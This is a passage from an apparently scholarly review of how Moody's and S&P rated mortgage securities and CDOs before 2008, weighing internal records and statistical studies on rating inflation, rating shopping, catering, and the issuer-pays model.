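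Moody's faced the same pressure and changed its definition of Aaa, which was based on a published limit for expected loss. In March 2004, an internal memo warned executives that Moody's might not be able to compete in synthetic CDOs under its Aaa limit. The next month, a committee let analysts use a looser limit, the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the limits for Aaa and for Aa1, one grade below. If the Aaa limit were $16 per $1 million and the Aa1 limit were ten times higher, the geometric mean would be about $51, so a bond could have about three times the expected loss and still be rated Aaa.

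The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Moody's sets out the committee's reasons. Its members thought the published Aaa limit was far stricter than the default history of corporate bonds justified, more so than the limit for any other grade. They also called the strict limit "a serious business issue". According to the minutes, the looser limit was "certainly ad hoc", though apparently justified, and Moody's would make no formal announcement. By 2005 Moody's had extended the looser limit to ordinary CDOs. In 2006 it let each group that rated structured products choose among the published limit, the geometric mean and the ordinary average, which would be $88 in the example.

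Moody's had a technical argument and a commercial motive for loosening the limit, and no document can show how much each influenced the decision. Its concealment of the change is easier to judge, because many of the banks arranging CDOs knew about the looser limit while Moody's published nothing about it for investors in general. Moody's also recognized internally that the change mattered. In May 2007 its analysts began adding an extra stress when they rated CDOs made from other CDOs' Aaa tranches, because they knew those tranches had met only the looser limit.

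### Warnings inside S&P before the downgrades

S&P had a surveillance group that monitored mortgage securities after their sale. In November 2006, the group's head sent executives a spreadsheet titled "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, badly overdue loans already equaled at least a quarter of the protection beneath the lowest-rated tranche. On February 7, 2007, the group recommended a public warning on the lower tranches of about 30 deals and closer private monitoring of about 20 more. Five days later, a committee that included people who rated new deals met and issued warnings on 18 tranches from 11 deals.

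The evidence about motive is mixed. The head of surveillance wrote at the time that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues later said she had regularly complained that executives stopped her from downgrading for fear of losing business. Another manager said he had been told that the head of structured finance, who worked outside the firm's analytical side, had decided on only "incremental downgrades". S&P acknowledged that he gave this secondhand account.

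The documents provide much stronger evidence of what S&P knew. By June 2007 its analysts had rerun all 18,000 subprime ratings issued since 1996. For tranches rated BBB or lower, badly overdue loans on average exceeded the available protection against losses. Yet from February until the mass warning of July 10, S&P kept rating CDOs backed largely by subprime securities without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected. The early warnings concerned the lower mortgage tranches. An analyst who expected those tranches to fail had good reason to doubt the AAA ratings of CDOs built from them, but the warnings do not show that S&P had stopped believing in the AAA tranches of the same mortgage deals.

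### Targets for managers

Moody's acknowledged that it gave many managing directors targets for both market share and rating quality, and left them to resolve any conflict between the two. One of them wrote in October 2007 that "we hand the dilemma off to the team". He was reflecting on his years rating corporate bonds, so this conflict did not begin with mortgage securities.

For most of 2007, Eric Kolchinsky ran the Moody's business that rated subprime-backed CDOs. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that his group "could not turn a deal down" and that managers' performance evaluations depended on market share (ThinkAdvisor, *Financial Crisis Committee Grills Moody's on Ratings Failures*, 2010). But in his Senate testimony, Kolchinsky (2010) described declining to rate a complex CDO because he thought Moody's could not model it. So managers could refuse a deal, at least when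 they could argue that Moody's had no usable method, though it would have been harder to refuse one on the grounds that a working model seemed too generous.

Kolchinsky also told senators about an email his manager sent him in October 2007, three months after the first mass downgrades. Moody's share of CDO deals had slipped from 98 percent to 94 percent, and the manager asked whether the drop was a reason for concern, a sign that issuers were saving money, or a blip. American Banker's *Moody's, S&P Execs Defend Their Precrisis Performance* reports Kolchinsky's complaint that the manager seemed to worry more about a small loss of market share than about breaking the law. The email shows how closely Moody's watched its share, but the comparison with breaking the law is Kolchinsky's.

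Kolchinsky's testimony needs some caution because he was in a dispute with Moody's, his former employer. Moody's suspended him in 2009, after he had warned its compliance staff of what he believed was a violation of securities law. According to StrategicRisk, Moody's said it suspended him because he would not cooperate with an investigation into his allegations. Kolchinsky disputed this. He still called Moody's "a good company" in the *Testimony of Eric Kolchinsky*, which he gave to a House committee after his suspension.

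Gary Witt, another former managing director, supports part of this account. He testified that Moody's management was so focused on competing with S&P for market share that it missed other dangers (Barr, 2010, *Tunnel vision at Moody's and S&P*). Witt had proposed improvements to the CDO model, and Moody's adopted some of them in June 2005. When later asked about that decision, he said he had not thought the ratings were wrong, but that Moody's was spending far too little on getting them right.

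At S&P, too little competition could have a similar effect. Frank Raiter, who had worked on its mortgage ratings, told Congress that the firm did not fund a more accurate model partly because it already rated 92 percent or more of the market, so a better model would bring in no extra revenue. *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, a report in the trade publication Risk, gives two other reasons: S&P's focus on profits for its parent company, and a disagreement among managers over whether they needed data on individual loans.

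### The agencies' defense

Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told the Senate that analysts had never faced pressure to inflate ratings to win business. The agencies also said the SEC's 2008 examination had found no compromised standards. Cox's emphasis on workload partly supports them, but he also criticized how they handled conflicts of interest. S&P later acknowledged that it had slowed the release of a model after a bank complained about lost business, so the examination cannot clear the agencies.

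Another complaint was that investigators had picked a few embarrassing emails out of millions. The Senate investigators were highly selective, listing 23 numbered exhibits under competitive pressure from hundreds of thousands of documents. The most famous message on the full list, an S&P employee's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", is evidence of little more than the employee's low opinion of the process. Other exhibits favor the agencies. One S&P employee wrote in 2005 that bending criteria to win a deal was "putting the entire S&P franchise at risk". Another wrote in July 2007 of never having seen a more ethical organization, and said that if S&P fell, the cause would be arrogance, not greed. The complaint applies less to the two settlements, which record decisions by senior managers and committees.

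The agencies' broadest defense was that almost everyone had misjudged house prices. Hill largely accepts this in *Why Did Rating Agencies Do Such a Bad Job Rating Subprime Securities?* (2010). Sophisticated investors with their own money at stake made the same mistake, and the banks that built these securities kept large amounts of the risk. Some people did see the danger, including the fund manager John Paulson, who made billions by betting against subprime securities. But so many others missed it that the agencies' error is weak evidence that they were lying.

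### Knowing falsehood or a "can do" attitude

Hill, a law professor, doubts that the agencies knowingly sold high ratings. Corporate issuers also paid for their ratings, yet the share of investment-grade corporate debt with the top grade fell from 25 percent in 1979 to 6.2 percent in 2001. For some kinds of security, investors insisted on a particular agency, so that agency didn't need to please the issuer. And if an agency were known to sell high ratings, its ratings would soon lose their value. Structured-finance lawyers told Hill that agency staff seemed to believe in their work and often demanded better loans for the pools.

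In her account, the issuer-pays model worked indirectly. It gave the agencies a "can do" attitude, so analysts treated the AAA rating as a problem to solve with the client and then came to believe in the solution. Raiter encountered this attitude in 2001, when he asked for data on the loans behind a CDO. His superior called the request "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE!!!" and told him to find a way to produce an estimate without the data.

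Hill recounts an episode at Moody's that the *Financial Times* reported. In 2006 Moody's gave Aaa to a new kind of security that was a bet on the creditworthiness of hundreds of companies. It later discovered a coding error that might have raised the rating by as many as four notches. Moody's corrected the code but did not tell investors. A senior analyst proposed three changes to the method. Moody's adopted two, and new securities of this type still received Aaa. It dropped the third because, according to an internal document, "it did not help the rating". Each change may have been defensible by itself, but a committee that chooses changes by their effect on the rating is not testing whether the rating is right.

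Hill's weakest argument is that the agencies would not have risked ruining their reputations for short-term profits. She also reports that investors barely changed their behavior after the ratings failed, and if managers expected customers to stay, inflating ratings was less reckless than she supposes. Her comparison with corporate bonds is also imperfect, because a company cannot redesign itself to earn AAA as easily as a bank can redesign a mortgage deal. Still, her account fits Witt's recollection and most of the documents better than deliberate fraud does. The problem she describes is also harder to fix, because a rule against lying does not stop analysts from persuading themselves that inflated ratings are sound.

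Internal records cannot show how often any of this happened. Hill cites a 2008 survey in which 211 of 1,956 investment professionals said they had seen an agency change a rating under pressure from an issuer, underwriter or investor. About half of the 211 said the pressure included a threat to take future business elsewhere. There were probably more than a few isolated cases, but several respondents could have been describing the same incident, and the survey did not measure what share of ratings changed.

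The records also don't show how much commercial pressure raised ratings overall. When Moody's removed the looser Aaa limit from its model in 2010, it announced that results at that grade had become about half a notch stricter. The Moody's settlement describes a larger discrepancy that came from a shortcut. From 2001, the mortgage group used a tool that imitated an older model's ratings without calculating expected losses on the lower tranches, and in October 2007 a manager wrote that a first check had found ratings "4 notches off". Nothing in the settlement suggests that Moody's adopted the tool to please issuers, although managers reviewing it in 2006 wanted to keep the required protection roughly unchanged. Measuring how much the agencies adjusted ratings upward requires data on hundreds of deals, including those that produced no embarrassing emails.

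## Statistical studies of mortgage and CDO ratings before 2008

Economists wanted to measure how far ratings across hundreds of deals differed from what the deals deserved. No record of the deserved ratings exists, so they used substitutes: the agency's own model, the opinion of a rival agency or another department, the interest investors demanded, and later losses. Later losses need the most care, because any rating issued just before a crash looks too high afterwards, however the agency arrived at it. The better tests therefore compare each deal's performance with that of similar deals from the same year.

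### What S&P's model supported and what S&P granted

Griffin and Tang obtained records on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 from one large agency, which their later work identifies as S&P. For each deal, the records include the scenario default rate, the output of the agency's main risk model. Losses on the CDO's underlying debts should exceed this rate only about as often as a AAA bond defaults. Fitch's published limit on the default probability of a seven-year AAA CDO, for example, was 0.08 percent. If the scenario default rate is 30 percent, the bottom 30 percent of the deal has to absorb losses and the top 70 percent can be rated AAA.

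On average, the model supported a AAA share of 63.4 percent, but S&P granted 75.5 percent. That 12.1-percentage-point difference meant that about $60 million of a typical $500 million CDO was rated AAA without the model's support. S&P granted a larger AAA share than the model supported in 84 percent of deals.

S&P added the most to the AAA tranche in deals where its model supported the smallest one. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model supported a AAA tranche of 42.6 percent of the deal, and S&P added 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth, 85.3 percent of the deal was AAA and S&P added almost nothing. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a deal that starts lower needs a bigger addition to reach any given size. Still, the additions made AAA tranches more similar in size than the model's results alone would have made them.

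S&P's published methods allowed its committees to consider factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash. Griffin and Tang found that these three factors explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the additions after accounting for the model's result and the amount of surplus collateral. They also examined a second S&P test, which measured how much loss a tranche could withstand given the deal's cash flows. If strong cash flows justified the additions, deals that passed this test comfortably should have received larger ones. In the 408 deals with the necessary data, they received smaller ones. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that there could still be a reason for the additions that they did not measure.

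By July 2009, deals with larger additions had suffered worse downgrades than others, even others of the same type and year. If the additions had reflected real strengths, these deals should have held up at least as well. An addition of average size raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by an estimated 26 to 48 percent, depending on which other factors the calculation includes.

Griffin and Tang found a second discrepancy, between S&P's published default standards and the ones it used. Before April 2007, more than nine-tenths of AAA tranches met only the published standard for AA, two notches lower. Around April 1, new deals began to meet the AAA standard, but S&P continued to monitor older deals under the looser one. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The looser standard raised the AAA share of a deal by about 2.7 percentage points. For tranches rated BBB or lower, however,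 S&P used a stricter standard than the one it published.

These figures come mostly from the 2009 draft. The abstract of the version published in 2012 gives no average for the additions, but it keeps the 916 deals, the pattern of larger additions where the model supported less, and the link with later downgrades. According to the abstract, 91.2 percent of AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the AA standard, and the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for BBB. In the draft, the additions and the looser standard together removed 14.8 points of protection, slightly more than the 14.4 points separating AAA from BBB in S&P's model. The draft put the resulting overvaluation at $86 billion, a rough figure that depends on the researchers' own simulation and on BBB yields staying the same however many BBB bonds were sold.

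### Two departments using one model

Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the S&P department that rated new CDOs with the surveillance department, which monitored them after sale. The surveillance department had much less reason to please the banks than the rating department, which dealt with them directly and had business to win. Both departments used S&P's model, so an error in the model cannot explain a difference between them.

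The rating and surveillance departments had both reported on 355 CDOs within 180 days of each other. Surveillance's estimates of the correlation between defaults were 14.9 percent higher on average. It judged the collateral at least one notch worse in 36.8 percent of deals and at least one notch better in only 9.9 percent. The differences also appeared in CDOs that had already bought nearly all their collateral, and in deals from before 2007, so neither later purchases nor the falling market explains them. Deals that the rating department had treated more favorably than surveillance had were later downgraded more severely.

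Under the surveillance department's assumptions, the average share of a deal that the model supported as AAA fell only slightly, from 67.5 to about 66 percent. That could still matter for a deal that had barely qualified. In about a fifth of the CDOs, at least one AAA tranche would have failed S&P's test under these assumptions, and the agency does not seem to have acted on this.

### Shopping or catering

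Shopping and catering lead to different predictions about bonds with only one rating. If agencies are honest and issuers shop, a missing second rating is a bad sign, because the issuer may have seen a lower rating and hidden it. Bonds with two AAA ratings should therefore perform better than bonds with one. Under catering, the second AAA may give investors no useful information, since the second agency may have granted it only to keep the business.

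Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, examined 30,499 securities, mostly mortgage bonds, that banks had put into 534 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007. The agencies were more likely to downgrade securities with a single rating, especially those rated only by S&P, as one would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. But more than 80 percent of the securities had two or three ratings, so Benmelech and Dlugosz doubted that shopping had caused the collapse.

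Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite for the CDOs' own bonds. Their sample covers 2,790 CDOs with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. CDOs rated by only one of the two big agencies had about 0.28 times the odds of an "event of default" of those rated by both. An event of default is a formal notice that a deal has broken a condition in its prospectus, such as paying its interest in full. After adjusting for the interest rate investors initially demanded, the figure was 0.37. The odds of an S&P downgrade were also about half as high for CDOs that S&P had rated without Moody's. Moody's downgrades showed no clear difference.

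The two studies cover different securities and dates. Banks chose which mortgage bonds went into CDOs, and *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012), which Griffin and colleagues cite, found that those bonds did worse than other mortgage securities. All 534 CDOs in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample had insurance from either MBIA or Ambac. Benmelech and Dlugosz's ratings for the securities inside these CDOs stop in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, while those of Griffin and colleagues run to June 2010. Griffin and colleagues repeated their tests on CDOs built only from asset-backed securities, the kind Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, and got similar results.

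Both findings may be right about the securities they cover. Issuers could have shopped for ratings on mortgage bonds, especially the minority with a single rating. Shopping alone is hard to defend as an explanation for the AAA ratings on CDO bonds. By value, 84.7 percent of the AAA CDO bonds that Moody's or S&P rated had ratings from both. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3 percent by value. An issuer that published both ratings had few others it could have withheld, perhaps only a low one from Fitch.

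The default comparison is stronger evidence against pure shopping than for catering. Only 11.1 percent of the deals had a rating from just one of the two big agencies. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks may have sought two ratings for marginal deals, or sold such deals to less sophisticated investors.

More direct evidence comes from both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, their estimates of default probability differed by an average of 30.3 percent, and their estimates of default correlation by 57.2 percent. Using the two sets of assumptions in a single model changed the AAA share by an average of 6 points. Even so, the agencies usually rated the same tranches AAA.

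Griffin and colleagues found that the size of an agency's departure from its own model depended on its rival's model, which would not be expected if each agency departed only for reasons of its own. When the Moody's model supported 10 points more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 7 points to its own model's result. When S&P's model supported 10 points more, Moody's added about 3.5.

Part of this link could come from the method. An addition is the AAA share granted minus the agency's own model result, so an error that makes the model result too low exaggerates both the addition and the gap with the rival. This risk is greater for Moody's, because it did not disclose its model outputs and the researchers had to reconstruct them. S&P's ratings also moved toward the Moody's model when Moody's was stricter, which fear of losing business does not explain. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks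 often designed deals around the Moody's model. The AAA tranches were closer in size to what that model supported.

The later downgrades make an innocent explanation less likely. An increase of one standard deviation in the addition raised the odds of a worse downgrade by 93 percent at S&P and by 32 to 42 percent at Moody's. Where S&P had been more pessimistic about the collateral than Moody's, it also tended to downgrade the bonds further, as we would expect if it had set aside real doubts to match Moody's. Catering therefore fits the AAA ratings of CDOs better than shopping alone does. Catering still depends on the possibility of shopping, because an agency has no need to match a rival's leniency unless the issuer can take its business there.

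### Mortgage ratings during the boom

Ashcraft and colleagues examined whether rating standards for mortgage securities stayed consistent from year to year. They predicted each deal's defaults from information available when it was sold, then compared the protection that agencies required for deals of similar risk. The protection required for a given level of risk increased from 2001 to 2004 and fell significantly from the start of 2005 to mid-2007. It fell because the agencies kept overall protection roughly level while the loans became riskier.

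In the agencies' defense, a Moody's executive had told the Senate that the firm raised its loss expectations and the protection it required on subprime pools by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. But by Ashcraft and colleagues' measure, the increases across the market were too small to keep up with the risk. The ratings were still informative, because deals with more protection generally did have worse loans.

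The decline in standards coincided with the peak in new deals, when catering models predict the most rating inflation. But Ashcraft and colleagues also found that deals with many loans to borrowers who had not documented their income performed worse than their ratings implied in every annual cohort from 2001 to 2007. Shopping could explain this, since such loans are harder to judge and agencies may disagree about them more. An honest failure to understand the loans could also explain it, and Ashcraft and colleagues say their results are not conclusive about incentives.

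A closer test of the conflict is whether agencies favored the customers who brought them the most business. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2011) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. The share rated AAA was similar for both groups in 2000 but then became higher for large issuers, and the gap was widest in 2006. They could not observe everything about the loans, so this comparison alone cannot show that the agencies were more generous to large issuers.

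Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, compared how much business each issuer gave each agency. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76 percent more business than it gave Fitch between 1999 and 2011, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount. These differences let them control for the issuer's general quality, which should affect all its ratings. Their final sample contains 620 European and 52 North American deals, so they could also test whether the problem was confined to American home loans.

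They converted all of a deal's ratings into one number by assigning each letter grade the average extra interest that bonds with that grade paid, then averaging these values across the deal's tranches, weighted by size. If AAA bonds paid an extra 0.5 percent and BBB bonds 2 percent, a deal that is 80 percent AAA and 20 percent BBB scores 0.8 percent. A lower score means better ratings. The measure improves on the AAA share because it also reflects any extra risk that a large AAA tranche pushes onto the tranches below it.

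Efing and Hau found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers with which they did more business. A one-standard-deviation increase in shared business lowered the rating score, on which lower is better, by 41 percent of its average, after controlling for late payments on the loans, cash reserves, insurance and other protection. The effect was larger for deals with many tranches and for those from 2004 to 2006. It appeared at all three agencies and was largest at S&P and Fitch.

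The causation behind such an association could also run in the other direction. An issuer might send most of its deals to an agency because that agency's normal method happens to suit them, which would be shopping among honest agencies. The study also measures only whether an agency favors some customers over others, so it would not show inflation that raised every customer's ratings equally.

### Whether investors priced the bias

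Investors who suspected inflated ratings could demand more interest. Jie He and colleagues found that during the boom years of 2004 to 2006, the extra interest on large issuers' mortgage securities was about 10 percent higher than on small issuers' securities with the same rating, or about $1,500 more a year on a $1 million bond. They found no significant difference in other years. By April 2009, the prices of large issuers' boom-year bonds had also fallen about 10 percent more, although for AAA bonds this result did not hold in every version of the analysis. Investors seem to have suspected some of the problem but greatly underestimated how much they could lose.

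Investors also treated a missing rating as a warning. Among mortgage securities below AAA, those with one rating had spreads (interest above a benchmark rate) about 9 percent higher than those with three. Morkoetter and Westerfeld (2009), in *Do Multiple CDO Ratings impact Credit Spreads?*, found that tranches with more ratings paid less interest in a sample of more than 5,000 CDO tranches. Griffin and colleagues estimated that AAA CDO bonds rated by only one of the two big agencies paid 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points more than those rated by both. On a seven-year CDO with an average-sized AAA portion, saving 0.04 points was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, roughly three times the typical fee for a rating.

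This caution did not help CDO buyers. They accepted less interest on bonds with two ratings, and those deals defaulted more often. Yields also showed no sign that buyers knew about either agency's additions or how far the two agencies disagreed on the collateral. Buyers could guard against shopping by counting a bond's ratings, but they would have needed detailed data from both agencies to detect catering.

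Even an accurate rating could mislead a buyer about what a CDO was worth. *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012) finds that the fair interest premium on a CDO tranche is much higher than on a corporate bond with the same rating. Even if both have the same chance of default, a senior CDO tranche usually defaults when the whole economy is doing badly and losses hurt most. An investor who paid the same price for both would therefore have overpaid for the tranche, even if its rating wasn't inflated.

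### Errors that did not need a conflict

A rating model can justify rating too much debt AAA even when nobody intends that result. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), cited by Griffin and colleagues, showed that valuing a CDO required great confidence in the model's inputs. Default correlation is the hardest input to estimate because the data may contain few episodes in which many borrowers defaulted together.

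A standard formula by Vasicek, which Griffin and Tang used as one of their comparisons, shows how much correlation matters. Suppose each loan in a very large pool defaults with probability p, and the loans' fortunes have correlation ρ because they all depend on the same economy. In a scenario so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse, the share of loans that default is

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × 3.09) / √(1−ρ) )

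where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that marks a one-in-1,000 event. If p is 10 percent and ρ is 0.1, 37 percent of the loans default. If lenders recover half of each bad loan, the pool loses 19 percent, so 81 percent of it can be AAA. Raising ρ to 0.2 brings defaults to 54 percent and losses to 27 percent, which leaves room for only 73 percent AAA. An honest analyst who used 0.1 when the truth was 0.2 would have given AAA to eight points too much of the deal.

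Researchers have found errors of about this size in the models used for real CDOs. In *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, Luo, Tang and Wang (2016) report that better correlation assumptions and adequate data reduce the AAA amount a model supports by 13 percent on average. A 13 percent cut to the 63.4 percent that S&P's model supported would be about eight percentage points, compared with the 12.1 points that S&P added outside the model. The published version, *Model specification and collateralized debt obligation (mis)pricing*, attributes a 5.4 percent increase in the AAA tranche to ignoring a hidden risk that all the borrowers share.

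CDOs built from mortgage securities were especially exposed to this mistake. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, home-loan securities made up an average of 70 percent of the collateral, and CDO tranches backed by housing made up another 19 percent. About three-quarters of these CDOs consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that relying on models that neglected economy-wide correlation was one of the main causes of the disaster. Griffin and colleagues point out that Moody's and S&P could have learned from each other's assumptions how uncertain these correlations were.

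Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, examines S&P's subprime ratings after the incentive to inflate them disappeared. Sales of new subprime securities fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost nothing in 2008. S&P could no longer win new subprime business by keeping its old ratings high, so if the conflict had been the only problem, the ratings should have become accurate. In July 2008, UBS analysts named 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade when the analysts named them.

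Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill because decades of income from issuers had given the firm little need to be good at credit analysis. On this view, the issuer-pays model did harm even where it offered no immediate reward for a high rating. He judges accuracy against UBS research, some of which he co-wrote, but the bonds' later losses support that standard.

Lack of skill is only one explanation for the slow downgrades. S&P still had customers outside the subprime market, and every downgrade was an admission of error. Agencies also said that investors wanted stable ratings, and they generally revised ratings gradually. Internal warnings at S&P also weaken Lucas's case, because they show that some analysts could see the trouble more than a year before UBS drew up its list. Still, his evidence makes it doubtful that ratings would have become accurate as soon as issuers stopped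 choosing the agency.

### How much of the failure the conflict explains

Final losses on AAA mortgage securities were much smaller than one might expect from the number of downgrades. Ospina and Uhlig studied mortgage securities without a guarantee from the government-backed agencies. The whole market for these securities had lost less than $350 billion by December 2013, or about 6.5 percent of its pre-crisis value, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. The blog post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes their finding that AAA subprime securities lost an average of 0.42 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for AAA securities backed by prime loans.

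A loss of 0.42 percent is $4,200 per $1 million, far above the $16 that Moody's allowed as the expected five-year loss on an Aaa bond, and Ospina and Uhlig concede that the loss was large. But an expected loss is an average over good times and bad, and these bonds went through a national housing crash, so their actual losses do not prove that an honest agency would have refused them AAA.

CDOs did far worse. By July 2009, about 35 percent of the original AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample had fallen to CC or D, at the bottom of the scale. The table groups their 916 deals by the type of assets they held. If S&P's additions had caused the collapse, the type of deal with the largest additions should have done worst.

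| Type of CDO | AAA share the model supported | Points S&P added | AAA share granted | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backed by corporate loans | 56.6% | 16.0 | 72.6% | 30.0% |
| Backed by corporate bonds | 62.4% | 10.4 | 72.8% | 24.0% |
| Backed by asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage bonds | 71.7% | 8.1 | 79.8% | 78.6% |
| Backed by other CDOs | 56.8% | 14.7 | 71.5% | 63.0% |

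CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities received the smallest additions and had the most downgrades. The additions help explain why some deals did worse than others of the same type, but not why this type collapsed. Before any addition, the model supported a AAA share of 71.7 percent for these deals, based on the agencies' ratings of the mortgage bonds inside them and an assumed correlation that turned out to be far too low.

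Without the addition, the protection under the AAA tranche of an average CDO of this type would have been 28.3 percent instead of 20.2. If the collateral had lost 25 percent of its value, AAA investors would then have lost nothing, compared with 6 percent of their money under the actual structure. If the collateral had lost 60 percent, they would have lost 44 percent instead of 50. The departures from S&P's model could therefore cause losses on an otherwise safe tranche in a moderate downturn, but in a crash that destroyed most of the collateral, AAA investors would have had large losses even without them.

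This calculation leaves out any effect of commercial pressure on the model. S&P had slowed the release of a new CDO model in 2005 after a bank warned that the agency would lose business, and its rating department used more favorable inputs than its surveillance department. The conflict may also have inflated the mortgage ratings that went into the CDO model. The conflict's full share of the failure was probably larger than the additions alone suggest, but these studies cannot separate the effect of commercial pressure from honest mistakes about house prices and correlation.

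## What happened when the payer or the number of agencies changed

Comparing two agencies' ratings on a single date cannot easily separate commercial pressure from honest disagreement. S&P, which issuers pay, and Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that charged investors instead, often rated the same company differently. Strobl and Xia, whose abstract appears in Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, found that S&P's rating was more likely to be the higher of the two when S&P had a strong reason to please the company, for instance because it had rated few of the company's past bonds. This is consistent with S&P favoring companies whose business it wanted, but the agencies also used different methods, which may have produced the largest rating differences for those same companies.

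*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. Issuers paid both S&P and Fitch, so something other than the payer must account for the difference between them.

A change in who pays gives a better test. Suppose S&P rates bonds half a notch lower than Moody's on average, then starts charging issuers, and the gap closes while nothing changes at Moody's. A permanent difference in their rating methods cannot explain the shift, because it existed before and after, and neither can a recession that affects both agencies equally. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It can mislead if something else happened to S&P alone at about the same time.

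### S&P starts charging issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings before S&P, which followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, using Moody's ratings as the benchmark. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

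S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.10 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's method would probably have affected other bonds too.

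This is good evidence that S&P became more generous relative to Moody's, and that the fee was part of the reason. But Moody's was already charging issuers, so comparing the two agencies' ratings shows that S&P changed, not whether it became less accurate. S&P's earlier ratings could have been right and its later ones inflated, or the earlier ones could have been too harsh.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that ratings improved after agencies began charging issuers. He examined the switches at both Moody's and S&P and found that once issuers paid an agency, its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of an agency that still charged investors. When the issuer-paid agency was more optimistic about a company than the investor-paid one, the company tended to earn higher profits later. Bonsall argues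 that a contract with the agency makes an issuer more willing to share unpublished information. An investor-paid agency has no such contract and may have to rely on public accounts.

### How ratings can become more biased and more accurate

The findings on the 1974 switch are compatible, because ratings can be too high on average and still distinguish good bonds from bad ones better. Suppose an investor-paid agency scores bonds on a 100-point scale with no bias, but its errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. An issuer-paid agency has inside information that cuts the standard deviation to 5 points, but it adds 3 points to every score to please its customers. Its typical error, including the bias, is 5.8 points, so it is still more accurate than the investor-paid agency.

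The table shows how often each agency would pass a bond if investors could buy only bonds that scored at least 70.

| True quality of the bond | Passed by the investor-paid agency | Passed by the issuer-paid agency |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 3% | 1% |
| 65 | 27% | 34% |
| 75 | 73% | 95% |

The issuer-paid agency is better at rejecting very weak bonds and recognizing good ones, but it passes more of the bonds that fall just short. An investor who knows its ratings are inflated by 3 points can subtract them and still benefit from the inside information. A fixed regulatory cutoff does not adjust for the inflation, so regulations that use one can cause harm even when ratings have become more informative.

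A little extra information can also outweigh a small bias. If the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of one full category, a bias of a fifth of a category raises the typical error by about 2 percent, and reducing the random error by about 2 percent would cancel that increase. Even if the average rise in 1974 was entirely favoritism, S&P's ratings could still have become more accurate overall, although the bias would have been larger than average for the bonds whose ratings rose.

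Bonsall makes the stronger claim that the rise in ratings found by Jiang and colleagues was itself a sign of better information. This is harder to accept because inside information includes bad news as well as good, so it should not raise ratings on average unless companies mostly share the good news or an agency without inside information rates cautiously. Either is possible, and both would matter most for risky companies, which could explain why ratings rose for lower-quality bonds. But neither obviously explains why ratings also rose for bonds with higher fees. S&P probably acquired better information and a reason to be lenient at the same time, and a single switch cannot show how much of the rise came from each.

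### Moody's becomes a separate company

Moody's stock market listing changed the agency's incentives without changing who paid it or what issuers told it. The business information company Dun & Bradstreet had owned Moody's since 1962 and spun it off on October 4, 2000. Senior executives received stock and options in the new company, so they had more to gain from higher revenue. Former employees told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the listing turned a cautious, almost academic firm into one that put revenue first. McDaniel, the chief executive, said he had seen no particular difference in culture.

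*Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2012) tested the employees' account by comparing Moody's with S&P, which remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout. The paper used corporate bonds because both agencies rated about 99 percent of them. From 1995 to 1999, Moody's rated 5,722 new bonds an average of 0.30 notches lower than S&P did. From 2001 to 2005, it rated 2,783 new bonds an average of 0.29 notches higher. The shift was more than half a notch, or 0.85 notches after adjusting for differences between the companies and bonds in the two periods.

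Several details suggest that commercial pressure influenced the ratings. Moody's rated large issuers and companies close to a better grade relatively harshly before the listing and relatively generously afterwards. S&P's ratings did not measurably change over the period, so the shift came mainly from Moody's. The difference was slight in 2001 and grew later, as one would expect if a firm's culture changed gradually.

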